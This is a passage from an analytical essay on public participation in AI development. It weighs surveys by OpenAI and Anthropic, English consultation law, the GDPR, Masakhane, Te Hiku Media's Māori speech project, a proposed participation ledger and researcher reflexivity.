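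After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. The researchers also made a shorter version with at most four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt. To test whether the criteria captured what people wanted, they asked 982 people, including the 685 who had returned, to rank new replies to 140 of the prompts. When two replies had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. That is better than chance but far from perfect, which is unsurprising because people also disagree with one another.

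In one example, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The short list of criteria includes encouraging the parent to express unconditional love and providing conversation starters with a short script. The chat version of GPT-5 did neither, while the version that reasons before it answers did both. The chat version's failure has no automatic consequence. Hitzig and colleagues suggest that anyone who thinks a model should not promote unconditional love as a norm can give that criterion less weight or delete it, then see whether the ranking of models changes.

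This makes sense for a research tool, and Hitzig and colleagues are clear that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's, and that a low score is not in itself evidence of a problem with a product. But it means that the criteria do not oblige anyone to do anything. If OpenAI had promised to publish an explanation whenever a released model failed a criterion with very wide support, participants would have had some influence through the same data.

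Interviews can have the same limitation. In December 2025, Anthropic reported on interviews an AI system conducted with 1,250 professionals about how they use AI at work. Interviews let people raise things no questionnaire would have listed, and using an AI interviewer makes them affordable on a large scale. But if an organiser never says which decision the interviews are for, nobody can check later whether they affected it.

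### What the law accepts as consultation

English courts ask more of public bodies than AI companies ask of themselves. In a 1985 case about school closures in Brent, a court accepted four requirements for a fair consultation, now known as the Gunning principles:

- The public body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
- It must give enough reasons for people to consider the proposals intelligently and respond.
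- It must allow enough time for this.
- It must take the responses conscientiously into account when it makes its decision.

The Supreme Court endorsed these principles in 2014, in a case somewhat like the benefits office's. The London borough of Haringey had consulted residents on a plan to give poorer households less help with their council tax, after central government cut the funding. The council implied in its consultation material that the reduction was unavoidable, and did not explain that it could have raised taxes, drawn on its reserves or cut other services instead. The court held that the consultation was unfair because residents could not respond sensibly without knowing about the alternatives the council had rejected. Arnstein had made much the same complaint about the playground surveys.

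New Haven's meeting would probably have failed the first principle, because officials had already finished the proposal, and perhaps the second. If the benefits office were in England, it could defend its survey as a consultation on how to measure income. Defending it as a consultation on whether to use a model would be much harder, because the office had already decided to use one and did not ask respondents about it.

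The principles do not apply to private companies such as OpenAI, but they are a useful yardstick. OpenAI's exercise does fairly well on the fourth, since the company reviewed the disagreements and gave reasons for what it rejected. It does poorly on the second, because participants never read the rules they were helping to revise and nobody explained to them why OpenAI restricted tailored political content.

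European data protection law does apply to private companies, but it requires less. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must assess the likely effects before it processes personal data in a way that poses a high risk to people. It must also, "where appropriate", seek the views of those people or their representatives on the intended processing (Article 35(9)). This duty does not override the protection of commercial or public interests or the security of the processing.

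A survey can satisfy this duty. The European data protection authorities' 2017 guidelines list surveys of future customers among the acceptable methods, along with general studies and questions to staff representatives. The authorities expect an organisation to record its reasons if it goes ahead against people's views or decides not to ask for them.

Judged by the three questions at the start, the GDPR does reasonably well on timing, because the assessment has to come before the processing. It is weaker on who must respond. An organisation can keep its reasons for disagreeing in an internal file, and the Regulation doesn't generally require it to publish the assessment or send it to the people it asked. The benefits office could therefore comply by surveying applicants, disagreeing with them and writing down why, without telling them.

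Neither legal standard gives respondents the final say. An English council may still do what it had planned after conscientiously considering every response, as long as it was open to persuasion. Arnstein would call this tokenism, although the law accepts it as consultation. Even so, an organiser who met all four Gunning principles would treat respondents much better than most surveys do.

### Binding the developer

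Aviv Ovadya and colleagues have proposed a scale of "democracy levels" for AI, based largely on whether a public process binds the organisation in charge. At the lowest level, the organisation decides alone. Above that, a public process informs its decisions, but the organisation can ignore the result. Higher up, the result is binding, and at the highest levels the public also controls the process itself.

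OpenAI's work on the Model Spec belongs at the level where the public only informs the decision, since the company described participants' preferences as one consideration among several. The CoVal dataset belongs there at best, because no decision depended on it. Anthropic's interviews also belong there at best, unless the company has tied them to a particular decision.

Collective Constitutional AI is harder to classify because the public had different degrees of influence over two models. For the experimental model, the votes largely determined which principles were included, apart from the researchers' moderation, rewording and later choice of cut-off. For Claude, the company was free to take one principle and leave the rest. Anthropic thus gave the public the most influence over the decision that affected people least. That may have been a prudent way to test a new method, but a company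 would set a stronger precedent by doing the same with a model that people use.

A developer could let survey answers change some of its rules without giving up control of all of them. OpenAI distinguishes hard rules, which guard against serious harm, from defaults, such as tone and style, which users can change. A mistaken default is fairly easy to correct, so a company could keep control of the hard rules and promise, before sending out a survey, to adopt any default that wins enough support across opinion groups. For the hard rules, it could at least promise to publish a reasoned reply to every widely supported proposal, preferably after giving people time to discuss the risks.

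Such a promise would also make the company's account easier to check. If OpenAI had announced beforehand that 85% support would change a default, anyone with the data could have counted the responses and compared the result with the next Model Spec. As things stand, outsiders can see that the wording on political content changed after the survey, but they must take the company's word that the survey was the reason.

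## Empowerment and reciprocity: what participants control and what they get back

If OpenAI adopted every default that won 85% support, respondents would have some control over how its chatbots behave but no claim to anything the company earned from the improvement. Birhane and colleagues treat control and return as separate requirements. Empowerment is how much participants shape the terms of their participation and, ultimately, the product. Reciprocity is a two-way relationship in which participants end up better off overall and receive a fair return for what they contribute.

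Birhane and colleagues also write that an empowering process is often reciprocal, which makes sense because people who help run a project can make sure they benefit from it. But empowerment and reciprocity can each occur without the other. If the benefits office paid applicants £200 each to fill in its questionnaire and used the answers to halve its waiting times, applicants would benefit without deciding anything. If a claimants' association wrote the income rule itself, and a software company copied the rule into a product it sold to other benefits offices, the association would have made an important decision but received none of the money.

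Two of the projects that Birhane and colleagues examine differ in what participants did and who controlled the results. In Masakhane, which works on machine translation for African languages, members ran the research themselves and gave the results away. In a Māori speech project, most contributors did one small task, but a Māori organisation kept control of what they produced.

### Masakhane

Researchers founded Masakhane in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, a machine learning school. Africa has more than 2,000 living languages, and most of them have no labelled data for training language technology. Researchers were also scarce, with African institutions accounting for five of the 2,695 affiliations at the field's five major conferences in 2018. *Masakhane* (2020) describes the project's aims as building a research community in Africa, producing data and tools, and finding ways of working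 that other communities could copy. The paper's author list begins with ∀, the logic symbol meaning "for all", to represent the whole community.

*Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (∀, Nekoto and colleagues, 2020) describes a project that more than 400 people from at least 20 countries joined within a year. Members needed no qualifications and had no fixed roles. Someone might join to translate teaching material into their own language, then learn from tutorials and a mentor how to train a translation model, and later advise others on what text to collect. Members met weekly by video, voted on the agendas, and published the notes so that people with little time could miss a meeting and still follow the work.

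The group produced 46 benchmarks, each giving later researchers a trained model and a test score to improve on. Most cover translation from English or French into one of 41 African languages. The 33 members who contributed them each chose the languages they most wanted covered. A survey organiser would instead have listed the languages and asked people to rank them.

Members also judged whether the models worked. Most of the training text came from a collection created by missionaries, and the automatic test used sentences from the same source. Eleven volunteers, often with help from family or friends, corrected 707 translations of other material in ten days. The model for Fon, a West African language, scored 31 out of 100 on the automatic test but only 15 on sentences about COVID-19. The model for Dendi fell from 22 to less than 1, a failure that a developer who could not read Dendi would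 have had no way to notice. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the volunteers' corrections served as the reference for the second, but the automatic test had overstated the models' quality for most of the languages.

The COVID-19 sentences came from a survey, so the corrected translations could be used to ask people its questions in their own languages. Members also collected new text. A Nigerian team translated its own writings, including undergraduate theses, into Yoruba and Igbo, and a Namibian member held sessions with Damara speakers to record phrases about clothing, songs and prayers.

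Birhane and colleagues regard all this as empowerment and add that the project aimed to create ways for people to object or veto. ∀ and colleagues' description of their methods mentions votes on agendas but no veto procedure. Members could probably stop work on a language by declining to do it, which is a real power in a project that runs on volunteers, though less secure than a written rule.

The people with this power were also a small and unusual group. Yoruba alone has about 40 million speakers, and they did not elect Masakhane's members. Members needed an internet connection and free time, and many of the authors worked at universities or technology companies. As evidence of the community's health, ∀ and colleagues report that 86.5% of respondents to a voluntary survey said it had helped them find mentors or collaborators. That is probably 32 of 37 people, since ∀ gives 37 respondents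 for what seems to be the same survey. People who had stopped participating were unlikely to answer it. Masakhane is good evidence that a project can give its members control, but it does not show that speakers in general had any.

### Who gains from Masakhane's work

Masakhane released its data, models and code for anyone to use. Birhane and colleagues warn that companies could use them to improve their own products without supporting the community. Because companies have more data and computing power than most speakers of African languages, they may benefit most. They could also become the "legitimate arbiters" of these languages, with more influence than the speakers over which spellings and dialects software accepts. Masakhane's members can vote on the next week's agenda, but their votes do not bind companies that have downloaded the files.

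Birhane and colleagues present this as a risk, not as something that had already happened. There is also a good case for open release, which lets a student in Windhoek or a small firm in Lagos build on the work without asking permission. A licence strict enough to keep out large companies might also keep out the student and the small firm. Masakhane's founders wanted other researchers to use what they made. If members choose to give their work away, others' profits result partly from that choice, though members who chose this in 2020 may not have foreseen how valuable language data would become.

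The community has since moved beyond translation. In 2021, its members published MasakhaNER, a dataset in ten African languages for training software to recognise the names of people, places and organisations. Funders and companies have also entered the field. *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a programme for languages that more than 500 million people speak, with uses in health, farming and justice. In September 2026, the company Tether released models that translate 19 African languages offline on a phone or laptop (Whitehead, *Tether Releases Open Offline Translation Models for 19 African Languages*, 2026). A free model like this could serve speakers well, so its release is not in itself capture. Whether the exchange is fair depends on whose data went into the model and what those people received.

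### Informedness, consent and agency

Most people whose words train AI systems never joined a group like Masakhane. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, interviewed 12 people who influence AI systems without having a direct contract with one: three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers. They rework Arnstein's ladder into three rungs, each of which depends on the ones below it. People must be informed about what they are taking part in, then be free to consent or refuse, and then have agency, meaning they can shape what comes of their participation.

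The interviews show how people can face obstacles at each stage. A former Mechanical Turk worker said that most workers skip long consent documents because "time is money". She realised what her labelling might be for only when a task involved tagging photographs of border crossings, and she stopped. A volunteer moderator of an online community knew that her work was training language models, but could refuse only by leaving the community. A paid moderator agreed to work that the company described as slightly challenging, and then had to watch gruesome videos of the war in her home country. One activist described the result as "participants without agency".

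Ajmani and colleagues also interviewed a contented data worker who labelled therapy sessions for a mental health company. She understood the purpose of the work and could ask for a different session when one was too distressing. Her case shows that the lower two rungs are achievable in paid work, though choosing to skip a session gives a worker less control than deciding what the company builds.

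Twelve interviews are too few to establish how common any of this is, and Ajmani and colleagues recruited partly through activists' mailing lists and moderators' forums, where they were likely to find people with grievances. Their opening examples also fit the ladder badly. Hollywood writers went on strike over AI, and Reddit moderators closed more than 8,000 forums to the public in protest at the company's data deals. Both groups exercised agency because nobody had properly obtained their consent. The order of the rungs therefore works better as a set of duties for organisers than as a description of how people gain power.

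The benefits office's questionnaire would meet the duty to inform reasonably well if it explained the model's purpose and what the office had already decided. Applicants could consent to the form but not to the model, and they had no agency over either.

Ajmani and colleagues describe asking for feedback and revising the system as one way to give people agency. One developer they interviewed does this on a large scale with user surveys. By their definition, though, a survey gives people agency only if their answers can change something. Another interviewee, who builds farming tools, offers a stronger example. He asked farmers what they needed, built a model, let them use it, and improved it in response to their comments before deploying it. The farmers could tell whether he had listened by using the next version.

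### The Māori speech project

Te Hiku Media is a charitable media organisation in the far north of New Zealand. It belongs collectively to five iwi, or tribes, according to RNZ, the country's public broadcaster. It had thousands of hours of recordings of native speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language, and wanted software to transcribe them. Training that software required labelled speech, so the team began by recording elders, but they needed far more, including speech from children and second-language speakers.

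In 2018, Te Hiku Media asked the public to read phrases aloud. More than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases in ten days, recording more than 300 hours of speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. That averages about 80 phrases and seven minutes of speech per person. Birhane and colleagues report that the community also annotated and cleaned the data.

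Companies might have found these recordings useful, and the community faced pressure to share them in the name of open data. It refused, arguing that sharing would let companies shape the future of the language through tools made by people with no connection to it. Te Hiku holds the recordings under what it calls a Kaitiakitanga licence, from the Māori word for guardianship, which lets it use them only for the benefit of Māori. According to Birhane and colleagues, any technology that uses the data must benefit Māori people directly and primarily, and the Māori community must build it.

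The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* recounts that Te Hiku made its transcription tool with Dragonfly Data Science, a local technology company. Te Hiku also uses NVIDIA software. The rule is strict about who controls the data and who benefits, but it allows outside help as long as Māori direct the work and nobody else acquires the recordings.

Birhane and colleagues present the project as an example of high reciprocity and participation throughout. For the people who read the phrases, participation throughout seems a less apt description than high reciprocity, because reading out prepared sentences is a narrow task, much like labelling images or ticking boxes. The organisation that held their recordings belonged to the tribes and had bound itself to a purpose, which protected these contributors more than their own say did.

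This arrangement depends on the organisation being answerable to the people it speaks for. Birhane and colleagues caution that the word "community" can hide differences in power, and note that British colonial governments in Africa in the 1920s ruled through local chiefs to look legitimate. Tribal ownership gives Te Hiku a much stronger claim to legitimacy than those governments had, but a young Māori speaker in Auckland might still disagree with its decisions and have little influence over them.

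### Returns, and the limits of refusal

Contributors have received a good deal since 2018, mostly tools rather than money. Te Hiku built the transcription service and a synthetic Māori voice. In July 2022 it released Rongo, an app that teaches pronunciation, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media*. NVIDIA reports that the speech model transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy. The government invested NZ$13 million in Papa Reo, a platform meant to provide language tools for Māori and other languages, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*. That funding began in 2020 and lasts seven years, so Te Hiku will soon need to replace it. ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, notes that the project now also collects Hawaiian, Cook Islands Māori and New Zealand English. New Zealand's business ministry has since funded Te Hiku to adapt its speech tools for climate change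 research.

Te Hiku has accepted similar limits when handling other people's recordings. In a project involving RNZ, the terms forbid rebroadcasting or reusing the recordings except as agreed.

However, refusal did not keep large companies from using the language. In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. These included 1,381 hours of te reo Māori, as Chandran reported in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (2023). That is more than four times what Te Hiku had collected in its ten days.

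In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023), Te Hiku's language team replied by asking where the developers of such models got their Indigenous data, who gave them access to it, and who gave them the right to build on it and release the result (quoted in Willison, 2023). The team also acknowledged that a single model able to transcribe many languages was a remarkable technical advance. Māori speakers may well find Whisper useful, but that would not be enough under Te Hiku's rule, because Whisper was not made to benefit Māori and Māori people had no control over how OpenAI made it.

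By refusing to share one set of recordings, Te Hiku protected them and was able to build its own tools first, but it could not protect a language that people also speak on websites and in videos. The dispute continued in November 2026, when the Māori technologist Amber Craig warned that value leaves the community whenever it hands data to technology companies (Hill, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, 2026). Craig argued that people should look after data as a treasure rather than treat it as property.

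### A ledger of contributions

Masakhane's members had control but no way to claim a return from outsiders, and Te Hiku secured a return by keeping the data. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a Participation Ledger, which would let people keep a claim to a return after handing over their contributions. The ledger is a shared, machine-readable record that links each contribution, such as a workshop comment, a label or a report of harm, to the changes it led to. Each entry also states what the contributor consented to and on what payment terms. Someone could, for example, allow a developer to test a model with their words but not to train one.

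For the benefits office's income rule, the ledger would first record that the office switched to a six-month average because applicants had reported irregular pay. Suppose an applicant then pointed out that the average can wrongly exclude people who have just lost a job. Someone who earned £1,500 a month for five months and nothing in the sixth would still average £1,250. If the limit were £1,000, the office would refuse them support even though they now had no income. The office would record the complaint, correct the rule and add a test to check that the system does not refuse an applicant in that position. It would run the test on every later version, so that a future supplier could not reintroduce the fault unnoticed.

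Mushkani adds Capability Vouchers, which would serve empowerment, and Participation Credits, which would serve reciprocity. A voucher lets an authorised representative, such as a claimants' association, ask the office to pause a function or set conditions on its use, for instance after a new version fails the test. A credit records that a contribution has proved useful again, as when the applicant's test catches a fault two years later. The organisation decides beforehand what a credit is worth.

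Credits suit an identifiable contribution, such as this complaint, much better than a survey total. If 800 applicants reported irregular pay and no single answer changed the rule, the office could divide £1,000 among them, but each would receive £1.25. Mushkani allows a group to be credited, so the office could pay the money to the claimants' association if the applicants accepted it as their representative.

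Nobody has yet shown that the ledger works in practice. Mushkani checked that sample entries fitted the proposed format, and compared the documents of four participatory urban projects with the information a ledger would need. Three projects fully described how they had recruited people, but only one stated its terms of compensation, and none fully documented how particular contributions had led to particular changes. The comparison shows gaps in documentation, but not that organisations would fill them if they had a ledger. Mushkani proposes interviewing procurement staff, community representatives and engineers to find out which parts of the ledger they could realistically use.

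The proposal has limits that a trial might not remove. A link in the ledger records what the developers say they changed and why, so a company could credit the public with a decision it had already made. Vouchers work only where an organisation has agreed to honour them, through its own rules or a contract with a supplier. Mushkani also warns that payments could attract worthless contributions, that organisations might fill in every field without giving up any power, and that a detailed record could expose people who complain. Exposure would be serious for people who depend on the office for their rent.

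### What the two requirements would ask of a survey

Applied to a questionnaire, empowerment and reciprocity lead to five demands.

| Requirement | Demand | What the benefits office would have to do | Can an ordinary survey meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Power over the questions | Let applicants add, rewrite or remove questions before the form goes out | No, because the organiser writes the form alone |
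| Empowerment | Power over the use of answers | Commit in advance to act on certain results | Only if the organiser adds a binding promise |
| Empowerment | The right to reject the system | Ask whether to use a model at all, and drop it if applicants refuse | It can record the refusal but not enforce it |
| Reciprocity | Results in readable form | Send a short summary of the answers and of what the office did | Yes, easily |
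| Reciprocity | A share in the benefits | Pay for people's time and pass on some of what the office gains | It can pay a fee, but seldom more |

The office can return results and still keep answers anonymous by storing respondents' addresses separately. Its summary of the results has to be readable, be in the languages respondents use, and report what the office decided, including what it rejected. Ajmani and colleagues went further in their interviews by checking their interpretations with the people concerned. An office with 2,000 forms could not do that with everyone, but it could show a draft summary to twenty applicants and ask what it had misunderstood.

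A share in the benefits is harder to define. A public office makes no profit from its model, but the model may save caseworkers time, some of which could go to helping people with appeals. A company could hardly calculate how much one person's answers had added to its revenue. Te Hiku gave its contributors tools they could use instead of dividends, which suggests that a company need not make that calculation. But Te Hiku's tools served the people who had given the recordings, whereas a better chatbot for everyone is a weak return for respondents in particular, especially if they have to pay to use it.

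Reciprocity also depends on the net return, because a survey can leave people worse off. Tahaei and colleagues cite British health surveys in which one agency found that 1% of Bangladeshi women smoked and another found 6%. The figures for the white European majority showed no such discrepancy. They also cite evidence that poor surveys have led governments and companies to delay action on the health of vulnerable groups. Respondents who received a fair fee for such a survey could still lose more from its results than they earned.

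An ordinary survey is least able to meet the demand for a right to reject the system. Birhane and colleagues ask whether people can refuse or withdraw without harm to themselves or their communities. An applicant may be able to ignore the questionnaire safely, but this does not stop the system, because the office can use other people's answers or build the model without any. Te Hiku's refusal mattered because it held recordings that others could not easily replace. Survey respondents hand over their answers individually and usually cannot take them back, so they have nothing to bargain with when the organiser decides what to do.

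### Is the comparison fair?

Defenders of surveys could object that Masakhane and Te Hiku are exceptional. Masakhane's members sought it out because they cared about language technology. Te Hiku had run a radio station for decades before it asked anyone for recordings. A benefits office cannot build that kind of trust for a single project, and an applicants' group it set up and paid for might be less independent than it looked. A questionnaire can also reach people who have no time for weekly meetings, whereas a self-organised community mostly hears from people who have already come forward.

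A questionnaire shouldn't be expected to do everything Masakhane did. It cannot turn an applicant into a programmer, and most applicants probably don't want to become one. Some of Masakhane's benefits are also difficult to weigh against a survey's because, as Birhane and colleagues point out, knowledge, confidence and social ties grow slowly and are hard to measure. A comparison based only on cost per participant would favour the survey simply because it leaves these benefits out.

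The objection is much weaker against Te Hiku. Its contributors each recorded about seven minutes of speech, roughly a third of the time that respondents spent on Tahaei and colleagues' pilot survey. The contributors did a repetitive task that others had designed, and many may never have attended a meeting. A questionnaire's shortness therefore does not excuse its organiser from saying who will hold the answers, what they may be used for and who will gain. An organiser can set those terms before anyone responds.

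The same standard would be unfair to a pollster who wants only to measure opinion and says so, but the benefits office is building a system that will judge the people it asks. Masakhane also used a questionnaire, to ask members whether the community had helped them, and nobody would call the project less participatory for that. Members who disliked the questions could raise the matter at the next meeting and vote on it, while the office's applicants had only the form.

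## Reflexivity: what researchers must ask of themselves

Applicants who have only the form depend on the people who wrote it to notice its faults. Reflexivity means that researchers look for such faults in their own work by examining their assumptions, power and purposes, and are ready to change course in response to what they find. Birhane and colleagues recommend reflexivity, along with empowerment and reciprocity, for every participatory project.

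A reflexive benefits office would have questioned its own choices before it wrote any survey questions. *Reflexivity in quantitative research* (Jamieson, Govaart and Pownall, 2023) suggests that researchers ask why they are studying this topic and not another, why they are studying this group of people, and why they are the right ones to do it. The office asked about irregular pay and missing documents because it had already decided to build a model. If someone had asked why the survey was about applicants' paperwork and not caseworkers' mistakes, the office might have written a different survey or found that it did not need a model.

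### More than a statement about the authors

Reflexivity involves more than a positionality statement, in which researchers describe their backgrounds and how these may affect the work. Jamieson and colleagues define reflexivity as what researchers do with their positionality, meaning what they know and believe. *A Preliminary Framework for Intersectionality in ML Pipelines* (2025) likewise treats the statement as only one part of a larger process.

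A limitations paragraph is not enough either, because researchers usually write it after the study is over. An office can admit that it surveyed only people who read English, but applicants who read only Somali are still missing from the results. If the office had noticed earlier, it could have translated the form. Alejandro (2026), in *The Future of Reflexivity in Practice*, warns that token admissions of bias can make researchers complacent, letting them take comfort in being morally aware while they go on working as before.

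Survey researchers have mostly left reflexivity to colleagues who do interviews. Jamieson and colleagues argue that people still choose the question, the sample and the analysis, even when the results are numbers. Boyd (2025), in *QUINTA*, gives an example from data science. Tarana Burke, a Black woman, had worked under the phrase "me too" for ten years before it became a viral hashtag about sexual violence. White women then came to dominate the online movement. A researcher who collects only the viral posts could count them correctly and still have a dataset in which Black women are hard to find.

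### The Data Cards Playbook

Birhane and colleagues discuss reflexivity mainly through the case of the Data Cards Playbook. A data card is a document that describes a dataset, and the Playbook provides group activities, with templates and instructions, for writing one. Participants identify who has a stake in the dataset and who will read the card, then evaluate and refine what they have written.

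Explaining a dataset to outsiders can expose its faults. Suppose the benefits office asked applicants to help document the past claims it planned to train its model on. An applicant might ask whether the records include people who gave up halfway through the form. If they do not, the model will learn nothing about those people, and the office could look for them. Birhane and colleagues consider this potential for critical evaluation an indirect benefit of the Playbook, and say it can build trust and a sense of legitimacy.

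But the Playbook gives participants fixed roles and clear tasks, and its goal is better documentation. Birhane and colleagues see little or no room for participants to negotiate what an AI system is for. Developers could still use a well-documented set of photographs in a system that targets refugees, and greater accuracy would not make that system less harmful to them. The applicant could point out the missing claims but not ask whether software should judge claims at all. The added legitimacy is then a problem, because the office could cite its carefully documented dataset as evidence that applicants had accepted the model.

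In the Playbook's defence, nobody documenting a dataset can decide the purpose of every future system, since others may use the data in ways its makers never imagined. A card could at least list uses that participants object to, though later users would not have to respect the list.

### Seventeen questions

Birhane and colleagues wrote their 17 questions to help organisers examine their own plans. They consider this especially important when powerful people or institutions call for participation. Their list has no headings, but the questions fall into roughly eight groups.

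| Subject | What organisers should ask themselves |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Do the project's goals support the community's interests? Can participants question whether the product should exist? |
| Trust | How will the team build trust? If people distrust it, what history explains that? How will it keep the conversation open? |
| Power | How will the team reduce the imbalance between itself and participants, and among participants? How can people disagree? |
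| Experience | How do participants experience the process? Is it more than a collection of individual experiences? |
| Refusal | Could people refuse or withdraw without harm to themselves or their communities? |
| Ownership | What do participants own, and how do they benefit? |
| Timing | Will contact happen once or recur? At what stage of development does it come? |
| Reopening decisions | Can participants influence decisions from earlier phases? Could the team change its data or collect more? Could it change how it will evaluate performance or harm? |

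It would make sense for the benefits office to start with the last row and list the decisions it could still reverse. If it has already signed a contract with a supplier and finalized the training data, even a sincere discussion of power may come too late to change anything.

Organisers can answer some of these questions only by asking participants how they experience the process. *Mirror, Mirror in the Field* (2026), a paper on interview research, argues that reflexivity should extend to how participants perceive the researcher. For example, an applicant waiting for a decision may take the office's survey for a test, even if the official thinks of it as a friendly request.

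### A pilot survey in six countries

Tahaei and colleagues examined one of their own surveys in this way. In July and August 2023, they asked people how existing AI systems might benefit them or put them at risk, and what stories they had heard about either. They also asked what AI system people would create with a magic wand, how that system might harm someone, and what would make an AI system trustworthy. They recruited 50 people through Prolific in each of Australia, Chile, Israel, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They discarded six of the 300 responses for failed attention checks and another 12 that they judged to be AI-generated or copied from the internet, which left 282.

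The preparation was fairly thorough. Five experts reviewed the questions. The team went through the draft with people who had spent most of their lives in countries where none of the authors had lived. They then tested the survey on six people and, in a second round, on five more.

The walk-throughs revealed problems that the team says it would otherwise have missed. For example, people in Japan might take a request for "stories" about AI to mean either real events or rumours and gossip. Fifty stories about AI destroying jobs could then be 50 separate events or 50 versions of one rumour. Japan was not among the final six countries, but "stories" can also be untrue in English. The final survey asked for stories from other sources, such as friends or news websites, without specifying whether they had to be true. This wording suits a study of how beliefs about AI spread, but not a study of how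 often AI harms people.

The team also learned that a question about ethnic origin might be crucial for Indigenous people in Australia. Respondents could describe their ethnicity in their own words, but the published table lists only White, Black, Asian, Mixed and Other, so readers cannot tell whether any Indigenous Australians took part.

The team tried to recruit 50 people in each of more than 30 countries but failed in many of them, so the choice of one country per continent was less deliberate than it looks. Israel was the only country in Asia, and nobody from China or India took part. Everyone had to be fluent in English, and the 47 Chileans recruited through a survey website cannot represent Chile, let alone South America. Tahaei and colleagues acknowledge that putting "cross-cultural" or "across six continents" in their title could have attracted readers, although the results did not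 justify either phrase.

Tahaei and colleagues report the failed recruitment in an appendix, which should help anyone planning a similar survey. *RelAItionship Building* (2025) describes a preliminary database, ParticipAIte, meant to help AI teams document recruitment and other parts of participatory projects in a standard way.

The team also made a philosophical assumption by asking about benefits and risks, which invited people to judge AI by its consequences. It could instead have drawn attention to duties by asking what rules a beneficial AI should follow, or to character by asking how people would describe a "generous" AI. Someone who thinks a machine should not judge benefit claims, however accurate it is, would probably find the question about rules easier to answer.

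Reflection led the team to avoid one problem but only to disclose another. Some respondents wrote in languages other than English, and the team considered using AI to translate and analyse the answers. It decided that doing so without telling respondents would be wrong, partly because a company might use their words to train its models. But when analysing the answers about trustworthiness, the team started from a framework by the US standards agency NIST, and acknowledged that this introduced an American bias.

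### Putting the questions to the pilot

The pilot gave participants little room to reject the technology. It was about AI in general, so there was no particular product to reject. The magic-wand question was also worded as if everyone wanted some AI system, and it required an answer of at least 100 characters. Respondents could have written that they wanted none, but the next question was how the system they had "just described" might put someone at risk.

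The survey does better at letting people refuse. Participation was voluntary and anonymous, and people who ignored the invitation missed a chance to earn $5 but did not risk losing a service they depended on. An applicant who ignores a letter from the benefits office has more reason to worry about the consequences.

The answer on ownership and benefit is uncomfortable. Respondents wrote an average of 211 words each, almost 60,000 in total. Tahaei and colleagues concede that respondents got no apparent direct benefit beyond the fee. They use the pilot mainly as evidence about surveys and report little of what respondents thought about AI. Respondents would have had to search for the paper to learn this, and someone who had described a fear of losing their job might be disappointed.

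The team contacted people once, before there was any system to design. The 11 people in the trial rounds could still revisit earlier decisions about the wording, but the 282 could not, nor could they correct the team's interpretation of their answers.

The team could have foreseen much of this before the main survey began. They still had time then to add a question about whether people wanted AI at all, or to arrange to publish a short summary at an address given on the form.

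### Questions for the next survey

Tahaei and colleagues draw on the pilot and their review of 44 papers to propose seven groups of questions for people planning surveys about AI. They think questions may be more useful than advice because many of the tensions have no settled answer.

- **Breadth and depth:** Should everyone get the same questions, in which languages, and who decides when a sample is balanced enough?
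- **Manual and automated work:** Would AI-written questions reflect the worldview of the AI's provider, and what use of AI must researchers disclose?
- **Influence on the design:** How can community members help to choose the topics and wording?
- **Trust:** How far should a survey address people's past mistreatment by researchers?
- **Mixed methods:** Can researchers combine a large survey with smaller, more detailed studies?
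- **Transparency:** What should researchers publish about their methods and data, and in what form?
- **Empowerment:** What will respondents gain?

The third group is particularly relevant to participation. Tahaei and colleagues accept that writing good questions takes professional skill, but say that affected people can help select the topics. For instance, the benefits office could let applicants choose wrongful refusals as the survey's topic, then have a specialist write the questions.

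None of the seven groups covers which pending decision the answers will inform. *Beyond the Mirror* (Trundle, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) offers prompts that would help here. One, which Glessmer (2025) quotes in *Currently reading Trundle et al. (2025) on "Beyond the Mirror"*, is about which answers would be "the least convenient, or least beneficial to me". For the benefits office, the least convenient answer would be that applicants did not want a model, and the office had not asked about that on its form.

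### Does reflexivity change studies?

Alejandro points out that there are no clear criteria for judging whether reflexivity works, and proposes comparing researchers' decisions before and after they engage in it. The recent examples below are researchers' own accounts and lack such a comparison, but some are specific enough to be convincing.

The clearest example comes from outside AI. In *Partnering With Teens With Past Suicide-Related Crises*, a research team working with teenagers met every week to discuss, among other things, the tension between empowering them and keeping them safe. The case study's aims came from these meetings. The team decided to find out what the teenagers thought of the safety procedures and asked about them in individual interviews.

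Keeping a journal can have a similar effect. For *Understanding trial informativeness in digital mental health*, the interviewer wrote a journal entry within 24 hours of each interview, noticed missed opportunities to explore people's views, and returned to those topics in later interviews. A survey organiser who sends everyone the same form at once cannot do this, which is a good reason to send it in batches.

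In AI, the closest example is *AI for Abolition* (2025). The researchers interviewed nine practitioners of restorative and transformative justice, which seek to repair harm rather than simply punish it. They asked the practitioners to check their findings and explored possible uses of AI with six of them. This work informed a framework for evaluating language models, so the practitioners had some influence over what would count as a good result. But much of the credit probably belongs to the practitioners' involvement rather than the researchers' self-examination.

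Other teams changed their interpretation but not their study design. In *Navigating Without a Compass*, a study of Chinese medical students' views on AI, a faculty member read one student's response as "fear of authority". A junior researcher suggested "strategic navigation" instead, and the team revised its analysis. In *Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops* (2026), the lead author began with a favourable view of AI in design workshops, and therefore went back to look for cases in which the images had made little difference. Both teams probably reached more accurate findings, but participants had no more say.

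### Reflection without power

Boyd acknowledges that reflexivity takes time and that researchers can confess excessively or come to see themselves as saviours. It can also leave the balance of power unchanged, because the researchers examine themselves, choose what to change and decide when they have changed enough. Trundle and colleagues warn that people can use reflexivity in ways that mask hierarchies.

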